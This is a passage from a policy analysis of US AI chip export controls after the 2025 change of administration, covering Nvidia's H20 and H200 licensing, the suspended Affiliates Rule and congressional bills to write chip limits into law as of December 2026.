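Two other national security rules from Biden's last two weeks are a useful comparison because they also targeted China but did not concern AI chips. On January 8, 2025, the Justice Department published a rule limiting the transfer of Americans' bulk personal data, such as health, financial and location records, to China and five other countries. The other rule, BIS's connected-car ban, applies to software from the 2027 model year and to hardware mostly from 2030.

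The new administration could have postponed both the car ban and the data rule, since neither had taken effect by the handover. It let the car ban take effect in March and the data rule in April. Justice Department officials meant to keep the data rule, but they said they would go easy until July 8 on companies trying in good faith to follow it, and they published a guide to help them.

### Lateness, target and industry opposition

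The table shows what happened to each measure by December 2026. The numbers in parentheses are days before the handover.

| Measure | Text | Enforcement | Strictness | Substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip rules of 2022 and 2023 (830 and 453) | Kept | Continued | Looser for some chips from January 2026 | Kept |
| Executive Order 14110 (448) | Revoked January 20, 2025 | Ended | None left | Voluntary arrangement from June 2026 |
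| December 2024 rule (46) | Kept | Continued | No announced change | Kept |
| Personal data rule (12) | Kept | Lenient until July 2025 | No announced change | Kept |
| Data-center order (6) | Revoked July 23, 2025 | Ended | Clean-energy conditions dropped | Partly kept |
| Connected-car rule (4) | Kept | In effect from March 2025 | No announced change | Kept |
| Foundry rule (4) | Kept and amended | Uncertain outside China from May 2025 | Tighter from November 2026 | Kept |

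Timing does not explain which measures survived. Biden issued six of these measures, including the AI Diffusion Rule, in the midnight period, and the new administration kept four. It kept two of the three earlier ones, the same proportion.

The target country is a much better predictor of which measures survived. The six that survived all restrict dealings with China or a short list of adversaries. The three that did not survive mainly burdened American AI companies or friendly and neutral countries. This sorting requires some judgment, because the AI Diffusion Rule was also meant to stop chips from reaching China. But its limits applied to Poland and India, and that was what the new administration disliked.

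Nine cases are too few to rule out other explanations. Two of the three lost measures were executive orders, which are easier to revoke than rules. Both also dealt with domestic AI policy, on which Trump had promised a different approach. But legal form can't explain why BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule and kept the foundry rule, which it had published in the same form one day after the Diffusion Rule.

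Industry opposition is a poor predictor of which controls survived. Nvidia attacked the AI Diffusion Rule, but its chief executive, Huang, also called the older controls on China a failure, and those stayed in place. Carmakers asked for more time to comply with the connected-car rule but did not stop it. The foundry rule may have met less resistance because the Bureau of Industry and Security said it answered requests for clearer compliance procedures. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025) still raised questions about particular provisions.

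Pressure from companies seems to affect how strictly the rules are applied more than whether they survive. Nvidia did not get the 2022 and 2023 rules repealed, but within a year of the handover it had won a better chance of getting licenses under them.

### Nvidia's H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the October 2023 rule. Its TPP of about 2,400 was half the main limit, but its fast memory made it good at running trained models. Biden left office without restricting it.

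On April 9, 2025, the new administration told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to sell China the H20, or any chip with similar memory or connection speeds. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and purchase commitments it could no longer use. Less than three months after the handover, controls on chips for China were stricter than Biden had left them.

In mid-July, days after Huang met Trump, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licenses for the H20. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the restriction as leverage in talks with China, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick linked the change to a deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales. No regulation set out this payment, and ECRA forbids charging a fee in connection with a license application.

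Moolenaar opposed the resumption. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI* (2025), he wanted to allow only chips slightly better than those China could produce at scale, and to cap China's total AI computing power at 10 percent of America's.

The relaxation hardly changed the flow of chips to China because Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20. Nvidia reported only about $50 million in revenue from the chip in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

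### The H200 and the 50 percent limit

In December 2025 Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 to China and that the government would take a 25 percent cut. The H200's TPP is about 15,800, the same as the H100's. That is nearly seven times the H20's TPP and more than three times the limit in the 2023 rule.

BIS put the policy into the regulations on January 15, 2026. The new case-by-case review covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, provided that they were already on sale in the United States. According to the Federal Register, an exporter must also meet several conditions:

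- American customers must not face delays, and production for China must not take factory capacity away from chips for them.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau must not exceed 50 percent of shipments to customers in the United States.
- The buyer must check its own customers and prevent unauthorized people from using the chips remotely. The application must list remote users with ties to China, Russia and six other places.
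- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment before it leaves the country.

The volume limit is looser than it sounds. If Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s to American customers, it could have sent up to 300,000 to China, six times the number of H100s that the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a country such as India or Poland through 2027 under its basic limit. The 50 percent limit also applies to each product separately, so a chipmaker can sell China large numbers of an older model that sold well in America, even if its American customers have since moved on to something better.

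BIS kept a presumption of denial for chips shipped to China from other countries and for Chinese companies' operations abroad. A company in Beijing therefore had a better chance of getting an H200 at home than in Malaysia. The rule was probably meant to raise money. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and the rule required them to pass through the United States, where Trump had just imposed a 25 percent tariff on them. The tariff let the government collect its share without a license fee.

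Moolenaar was skeptical of the policy. In December he had argued that China was still far behind and that even Huawei's flagship chip seemed to come from Taiwan and South Korea (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2025). If so, the United States had less reason to compete with Huawei by selling China better chips. In its *Letter to the Department of Commerce on DRAM Shortages and Export Licensing* (2026), the House Select Committee on China welcomed the protection for American customers but doubted that it would work. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered far more H200s than Nvidia could supply, and a worldwide memory shortage meant that exports could still leave American buyers short.

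### The Affiliates Rule and its November deadline

Trump's own officials tightened the controls with the Affiliates Rule. From September 29, 2025, the rule stopped organizations on the Entity List from using unlisted subsidiaries to buy restricted goods without a license. It also added listed organizations' stakes together, so the restrictions covered a company if two of them each owned a quarter of it.

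China responded in October with much wider controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30 and agreed to a truce. China suspended its new controls for a year, and on November 10 BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for the same period.

BIS estimated in the Federal Register notice that the suspension would reduce license applications by 245 over the year. That figure probably understates the rule's effect, because many exporters stop selling to customers that might be restricted instead of applying for a license.

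The truce seems to have affected other controls too. The website Legis1 reported that by mid-2026 BIS had gone eight months without adding companies to the Entity List, and that critics in both parties thought trade diplomacy had taken priority over enforcement.

The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026. Four days earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a notice extending it to January 10, 2027. BIS gave no reason in the notice, but the timing makes it fairly clear that the extension was part of a reciprocal arrangement with China. On November 9, China extended two suspensions of its own, also for two months. One covered export controls on 16 American organizations, and Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported that this extension followed from the eighth round of trade talks. The other concerned 11 organizations on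 a separate Chinese blacklist. Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026) dates the talks to September 20–23.

DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) also treated the American extension as part of the truce. If BIS does nothing more, the Affiliates Rule will take effect again after January 10. A short extension gives both governments another deadline to bargain over and leaves exporters unsure whether to keep screening their customers' owners.

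### Bargaining within a term compared with elections

These cases support a common suspicion that lobbying and trade talks threaten chip controls more than elections do. The table lists the main changes affecting Chinese buyers after the 2025 handover.

| Date | Days after the handover | Change | Effect on Chinese buyers | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 9, 2025 | 79 | License requirement for the H20 | Tighter | Concern about H20 sales |
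| July 2025 | About 175 | Promise of H20 licenses | Looser | Trade talks and lobbying |
| September 29, 2025 | 252 | Affiliates Rule | Tighter | Evasion through subsidiaries |
| November 10, 2025 | 294 | Affiliates Rule suspended | Looser | Trade deal |
| January 15, 2026 | 360 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | Looser | Lobbying and revenue |
| May 31, 2026 | 496 | Guidance on Chinese subsidiaries abroad | Tighter in practice | Confusion over older rules |
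| November 9, 2026 | 658 | Affiliates Rule suspension extended | Still suspended | Trade talks |
| November 19, 2026 | 668 | Limits on remote access and foundries | Tighter | Diversion cases |

None of the controls on chips for China became looser at the handover. Trump's officials ended a reporting requirement for American developers and later stopped enforcing a worldwide system that most companies had not yet had to follow. Dropping that system may have helped Chinese companies obtain chips through third countries, but it did not change what Nvidia could sell them directly, as the H20 and H200 decisions did.

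The H200 decision was the largest loosening of the period, measured by the computing power that Chinese companies could buy with permission. The AI Diffusion Rule would rank well above both the H200 policy and the Affiliates Rule in BIS's paperwork estimates, but those estimates count applications, and a single license can cover tens of thousands of chips.

The evidence for bargaining is strongest where Trump's officials reversed their own decisions. They restricted the H20 and lifted the restriction three months later, and they suspended the Affiliates Rule after six weeks. The same president was in office throughout, and a deal with China could explain each reversal. The influence of lobbying is harder to establish. Huang met Trump shortly before the H20 announcement, which shows that Nvidia had access but not that it changed the president's mind. The trade talks could have produced the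 same result.

The H200 decision is more ambiguous because it loosened a policy inherited from Biden. Another president might have refused despite the same lobbying, so the 2024 election may have made the decision possible, even though the decision came almost a year after the handover. A study that compared the rules just before and just after January 20, 2025, would miss this kind of effect.

We also can't conclude from one term that bargaining always loosens controls. Biden's officials mostly tightened chip controls between elections, in 2022, 2023 and 2024, although Nvidia had just as much reason to lobby them. Under Trump, some changes loosened controls and others tightened them, and scandal could also lead to tighter rules. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the November rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Huang, who had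 just stepped down from Nvidia and returned a week later.

The suspicion is therefore well founded for controls on China in this term, particularly for how strictly the government applied them, but not for measures aimed at American AI developers or third countries. The new president revoked Executive Order 14110 within a day of taking office, and no foreign government had to offer anything in return for the repeal.

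## The legislative record: attempts to write chip controls into statute

Trump's officials could reopen sales of the H20 and then the H200 in the middle of a term because ECRA left the decision to them. Members of both parties responded by trying to write limits on chip sales into law, which would bind the current president as well as the next. None of their bills had passed by early December 2026, but three were close to becoming law as part of the annual defense bill. A year earlier, Congress had written into law one Biden policy, the screening of American investment in Chinese technology.

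### What a statute adds, and how it can fail

A president can't revoke a statute. Congress has to repeal it, which usually takes 60 votes in the Senate, so a president with 53 allies there would need seven senators from the other party. Congress can't use the Congressional Review Act to avoid that threshold, because the act covers only agency actions.

A statute could also give courts a larger role. If Congress banned licenses for chips above a stated limit, challengers could cite a clear command, which ECRA rarely provides. They would still have to prove an injury, which might be easiest for an American AI developer that competes with the Chinese buyer.

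Export controls on commercial satellites show how long such a law can last. In the defense law for fiscal 1999, Congress reclassified these satellites as "defense articles" and moved control of their export from the Commerce Department to the State Department, because lawmakers were worried about technology reaching China. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) discusses this precedent. American manufacturers blamed the change for lost sales, and a European rival sold satellites free of controlled American parts. The restriction nevertheless outlasted two handovers between parties, in 2001 and 2009. Congress did not let the president relax it until January 2013.

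The TikTok law did much less, because Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it. Even then, Apple and Google kept the app out of their American stores for almost four weeks, until the attorney general assured them they would not face penalties. A chipmaker might be at least as cautious about breaking a statutory ban, since a later administration could prosecute the company.

Congress often writes laws that give the president ways around their restrictions. The Arms Export Control Act bars weapons sales to state sponsors of terrorism, but the president can waive the ban after finding a sale essential to national security. The same act lets the president skip congressional review of other arms sales in an emergency, as Trump did for Saudi Arabia in 2019. A law that only requires a license for a chip leaves officials free to approve every application. A temporary ban may expire before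 a new president needs it repealed.

### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act, which Banks sponsored, would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced AI chips to China and other countries of concern. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of its defense bill for fiscal 2026. House and Senate negotiators then dropped it from the final text. Khawam says this followed lobbying by the White House and Nvidia, and Banks later said Nvidia had spent $5 million on the campaign.

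The provision had supporters in both parties, but leaving it out did not endanger the rest of the bill, because few members will vote against a military budget over a missing chip rule. The compromise ran to almost 3,100 pages, and the Senate passed it 77 to 20, according to Roll Call's *Senate clears fiscal 2026 NDAA* (2025).

The January 2026 rule on the H200 kept a weaker form of the idea. It requires exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay American orders, a condition Banks's office traces to the GAIN AI Act, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Because the condition is in a BIS rule, BIS can remove it without asking Congress.

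### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, modeled the AI OVERWATCH Act partly on the law for arms sales. His committee approved it 42 to 2 on January 21, 2026, with one member voting present. Both no votes came from Republicans, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*.

Under the House text, Commerce would have to notify one House and one Senate committee at least 30 days before approving a license to sell chips in the H200's class to China or another country of concern. Congress could use that time to pass a joint resolution blocking the sale. Commerce would have to refuse licenses to sell those countries anything more powerful, including Nvidia's Blackwell chips, with no exceptions or waivers.

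The committee also tried to stop Nvidia from designing chips to fall just below the limit, as the company had done with the A800 and the H20. Its text would require Commerce to refuse a license for any chip that was powerful enough to need congressional review and first went on the market after January 1, 2026. A new chip with the same performance as the H200 would therefore be refused, though the H200 itself could still qualify.

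The bill would also have canceled existing licenses for these chips and frozen new ones until two weeks after the administration sent Congress a strategy for staying ahead of China in AI. It would have exempted some American cloud companies from licensing when they sent chips to friendlier countries and kept control of the chips.

Congressional review is probably the weakest part of the bill. Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales under the older law, and according to Khawam none has ultimately blocked a sale. The president can veto the resolution, as with one under the Congressional Review Act.

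Congress influences arms sales during its review mainly through an informal custom. The State Department shows a proposed sale to the relevant committees, typically 20 to 40 days before the formal notice, and generally waits if a senior member objects, though no law requires it to. In February 2025 the administration went ahead with $8 billion in arms sales to Israel despite such an objection. Khawam doubts that the same custom would develop for chips under an administration that opposes the policy behind the bill.

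The Senate's version was more favorable to the president. Banks got it into the Senate's defense bill for fiscal 2027 that July, and *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presented it as a way to write Trump's own restrictions into law. The measure would ban sales of the most advanced chips to countries of concern for 18 months. For less advanced AI chips, Commerce would have to certify to Congress that exports would not reduce American supply, take factory capacity from American orders or give unauthorized users remote access. Commerce could not approve exports in bulk without individual licenses.

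This version would make several conditions of the H200 rule a legal minimum. A later president could still be stricter by refusing licenses, but one who wanted to allow freer sales would have to meet those conditions or get the law changed.

The 18-month ban is less useful for preserving controls through a change of president. If Trump signed the bill on December 20, 2026, and the period began that day, the ban would end on June 20, 2028, seven months before the next inauguration. Unless Congress extended it, the next president would inherit whatever policy BIS had adopted in the meantime.

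### Tracking chips and controlling remote use

The Chip Security Act, which targets smuggling, would make Commerce require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad so that officials could check whether someone had diverted them. The text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose the method, which could be checking a chip's location electronically or inspecting the buyer's inventory in person. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a company could move incriminating evidence off-site before the inspectors arrived.

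That bill would require a future administration to have a tracking system, but not necessarily a good one. Chips would have to be traceable only "to the maximum extent practicable", and Commerce would decide what was practicable. Chip companies opposed the requirement. But according to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, that tracking was feasible.

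The Remote Access Security Act would amend ECRA to give Commerce clear authority over foreign customers' use of American chips over the internet. The House passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. It would settle the legal doubt behind BIS's 2009 opinion on rented computing power, but it would not require Commerce to restrict anyone. Even after BIS's November 2026 rule on data centers, a clear statute would help a future administration that wanted to regulate the rental itself.

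Another bill, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, after giving their governments 150 days to adopt matching controls. In negotiations, lawmakers replaced a ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement for American permission, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). This change, too, lets whoever is in office decide how strict the control is.

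### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Sponsors again used the annual defense bill because Congress almost always passes it. The fiscal 2026 law was the 65th in 65 years. Even a veto may not stop the bill. Trump vetoed it in December 2020, and Congress overrode him on January 1, 2021, nineteen days before he left office.

By mid-October 2026, the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Negotiators were already working on a compromise. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported plans to add the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts to the Senate's version.

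On December 3, Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed, so Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed. The same day, Scott opened a hearing at which Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes Scott as saying, "That door must be locked."

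| Bill | What it would do | Progress before the final negotiations | Status on December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Put American buyers first | Passed by the Senate in its fiscal 2026 defense bill | Dropped from the final law in 2025 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban the most advanced sales and let Congress review others | House committee, 42–2; added to the Senate defense bill | Cleared for the final fiscal 2027 bill |
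| Chip Security Act | Require tracking or inspections | Passed by a House committee | Cleared for the final fiscal 2027 bill |
| MATCH Act | Restrict chipmaking equipment and its servicing | Introduced in both chambers | Cleared for the final fiscal 2027 bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Extend ECRA to remote use of chips | Passed by the House, 369–22 | Related language in the AI OVERWATCH Act |

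Negotiators had not released the final text by December 4. According to Faisal, the deal combines the Senate's 18-month ban with the House's 30-day review and adds language on remote access that Senator Dave McCormick supports. Both chambers still had to pass the bill, and Trump had to sign it. The GAIN AI Act had been dropped at the same stage a year earlier, but this time congressional leaders supported the bills, which came amid a scandal about smuggled chips.

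### How outbound investment rules became law

The outbound investment rules began with a presidential order. In August 2023 Biden told the Treasury to ban some American investments in Chinese chips, quantum technology and AI and to require investors to report others. The Treasury's rule took effect on January 2, 2025, eighteen days before Trump took office. Trump left the order in place, and in February he said he would consider extending the restrictions to more technologies.

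That December, Congress put the program into the fiscal 2026 defense law, after dropping the GAIN AI Act from the same bill. The provision grew out of the FIGHT China Act, a bipartisan bill by the Texas Republican John Cornyn. The Senate Banking Committee's *Chairman Scott Celebrates Key Banking Committee National Security Wins* (2025) listed that act among the committee's priorities. Trump signed the defense law on December 18. The provision covers more technologies and countries than Biden's order and gives the Treasury until March 2027 to write new rules.

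Congress had failed to pass similar measures before. In July 2023 the Senate voted 91 to 6 to require investors to report such deals, but negotiators dropped the provision from that year's defense bill. Patrick McHenry, who then chaired the House Financial Services Committee, preferred sanctions on named Chinese companies. Another attempt failed in December 2024, when Trump and Elon Musk turned Republicans against the large spending bill that contained it. McHenry left Congress the next month.

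The president's position seems to be the main difference between the investment law and the GAIN AI Act. Trump had already kept the investment controls and wanted room to expand them, while the White House opposed the GAIN AI Act. Business opposition to the investment law was also less concentrated. Investment limits affect many funds and companies a little, but a limit on chip sales can cost Nvidia billions of dollars.

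Investors also had a working program to follow when Congress acted. The Treasury had defined which deals were covered, and lawyers had spent most of a year advising clients about those deals. The new law leaves much of the detail to the Treasury, so Congress did not have to agree on a list of thresholds.

The investment controls had therefore survived a change of party before they became law, so the statute can't be the reason they survived, although it may help them survive the next change of president. Congress has found it much easier to write a president's policy into law than to overrule it, which may be why Banks now describes the AI OVERWATCH Act as Trump's own policy.

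### Should chip controls be hard to change?

Export controls on computers are the best historical argument against fixed thresholds. In the defense law for fiscal 1998, Congress required exporters to notify the government before sending computers above 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) to countries including China and Russia. Within two years some desktop computers exceeded the limit, and Apple boasted in an advertisement that the government classed its new Power Mac as a weapon.

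The law let the president raise the limit, but at first Congress had 180 days to consider an increase before it took effect. Clinton raised the limit repeatedly, finally to 85,000 MTOPS on January 10, 2001, ten days before he left office. George W. Bush kept that increase and more than doubled the limit a year later. The law was workable because the executive could update the limit, although the waiting period was long for a fast-moving industry.

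The House version of the AI OVERWATCH Act has a similar procedure. Commerce could change the thresholds 24 months after the administration submitted its AI strategy, if other departments approved and Commerce consulted Congress for 30 days. Commerce would also have to update the strategy and find that the change would not harm national security. These steps would make loosening the thresholds slower and more public without requiring a new statute each time. They would also give a single department that objected considerable power to keep an outdated limit in place.

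Khawam proposes a law under which Congress would review sales of the most advanced chips, as it does arms sales, instead of banning them outright. Khawam argues that a ban can outlast its purpose because Congress is slow to repeal anything, whereas the arms-sale process has adapted to different threats over 50 years. The weakness of this proposal is that no congressional resolution has ever stopped an arms sale. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations instead wants to ban all AI chip exports to China, because he does not think any permissive policy can be enforced.

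Members of the House committee also disagreed about this. Darrell Issa, the California Republican who voted present, warned that "Congress is not a good regulator" and wanted the review to come earlier so it would not delay production. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted to ban the H200 as well but accepted review as a compromise.

Supporters of presidential flexibility also point to diplomacy. David Sacks, then White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, endorsed a post saying that the bill "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA". Sacks has argued that selling chips to China keeps its AI companies dependent on American technology and takes customers from Huawei. Flexibility has had some practical value, as when BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule in 2025 and China suspended its new rare earth controls.

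But if a president can trade away a control, China has a reason to demand its removal. If the law bans Blackwell sales, American negotiators can truthfully say that the decision is not theirs, and they can still offer concessions on tariffs, the Entity List and licenses for weaker chips. Khawam adds that a ban on sales to adversaries hardly needs an emergency waiver, since it is hard to imagine an emergency that would require sending advanced chips to China, Russia or Iran. Chow reports that the Chinese embassy warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains, which suggests that Beijing expects the bills to matter.

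Nvidia's position has shifted less clearly. Huang publicly opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act in January. At the December hearing, Banks accused him of now claiming to support the measure Nvidia had fought a year earlier, and Huang answered that he did not recall the comment. Nvidia now has less to lose. Faisal reports that the company has stopped selling H200s to China under license and has told investors to expect no revenue from the country, although less advanced chips brought in $2.4 billion there last quarter. Days before the hearing, Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies abroad to use software that can track its processors.

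The democratic objection is that a new president may have won office by promising a different policy, and an outgoing government should not be able to block it. The objection is strong against a rule issued five days before a handover, but weaker against a statute, which needs support from elected members of both chambers and often both parties. Policy on the H200 also probably influenced few votes in 2024. The objection becomes stronger as a law ages, because later voters are bound by limits chosen by a Congress they did not elect.

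Review dates partly address that concern if they are well timed. A ban that expired in June 2028 would make Congress decide during a presidential campaign whether to renew it, and Trump could still veto an extension. A January 2030 date would give the new president a year to study the control and negotiate changes, without the power to drop it on the first day.
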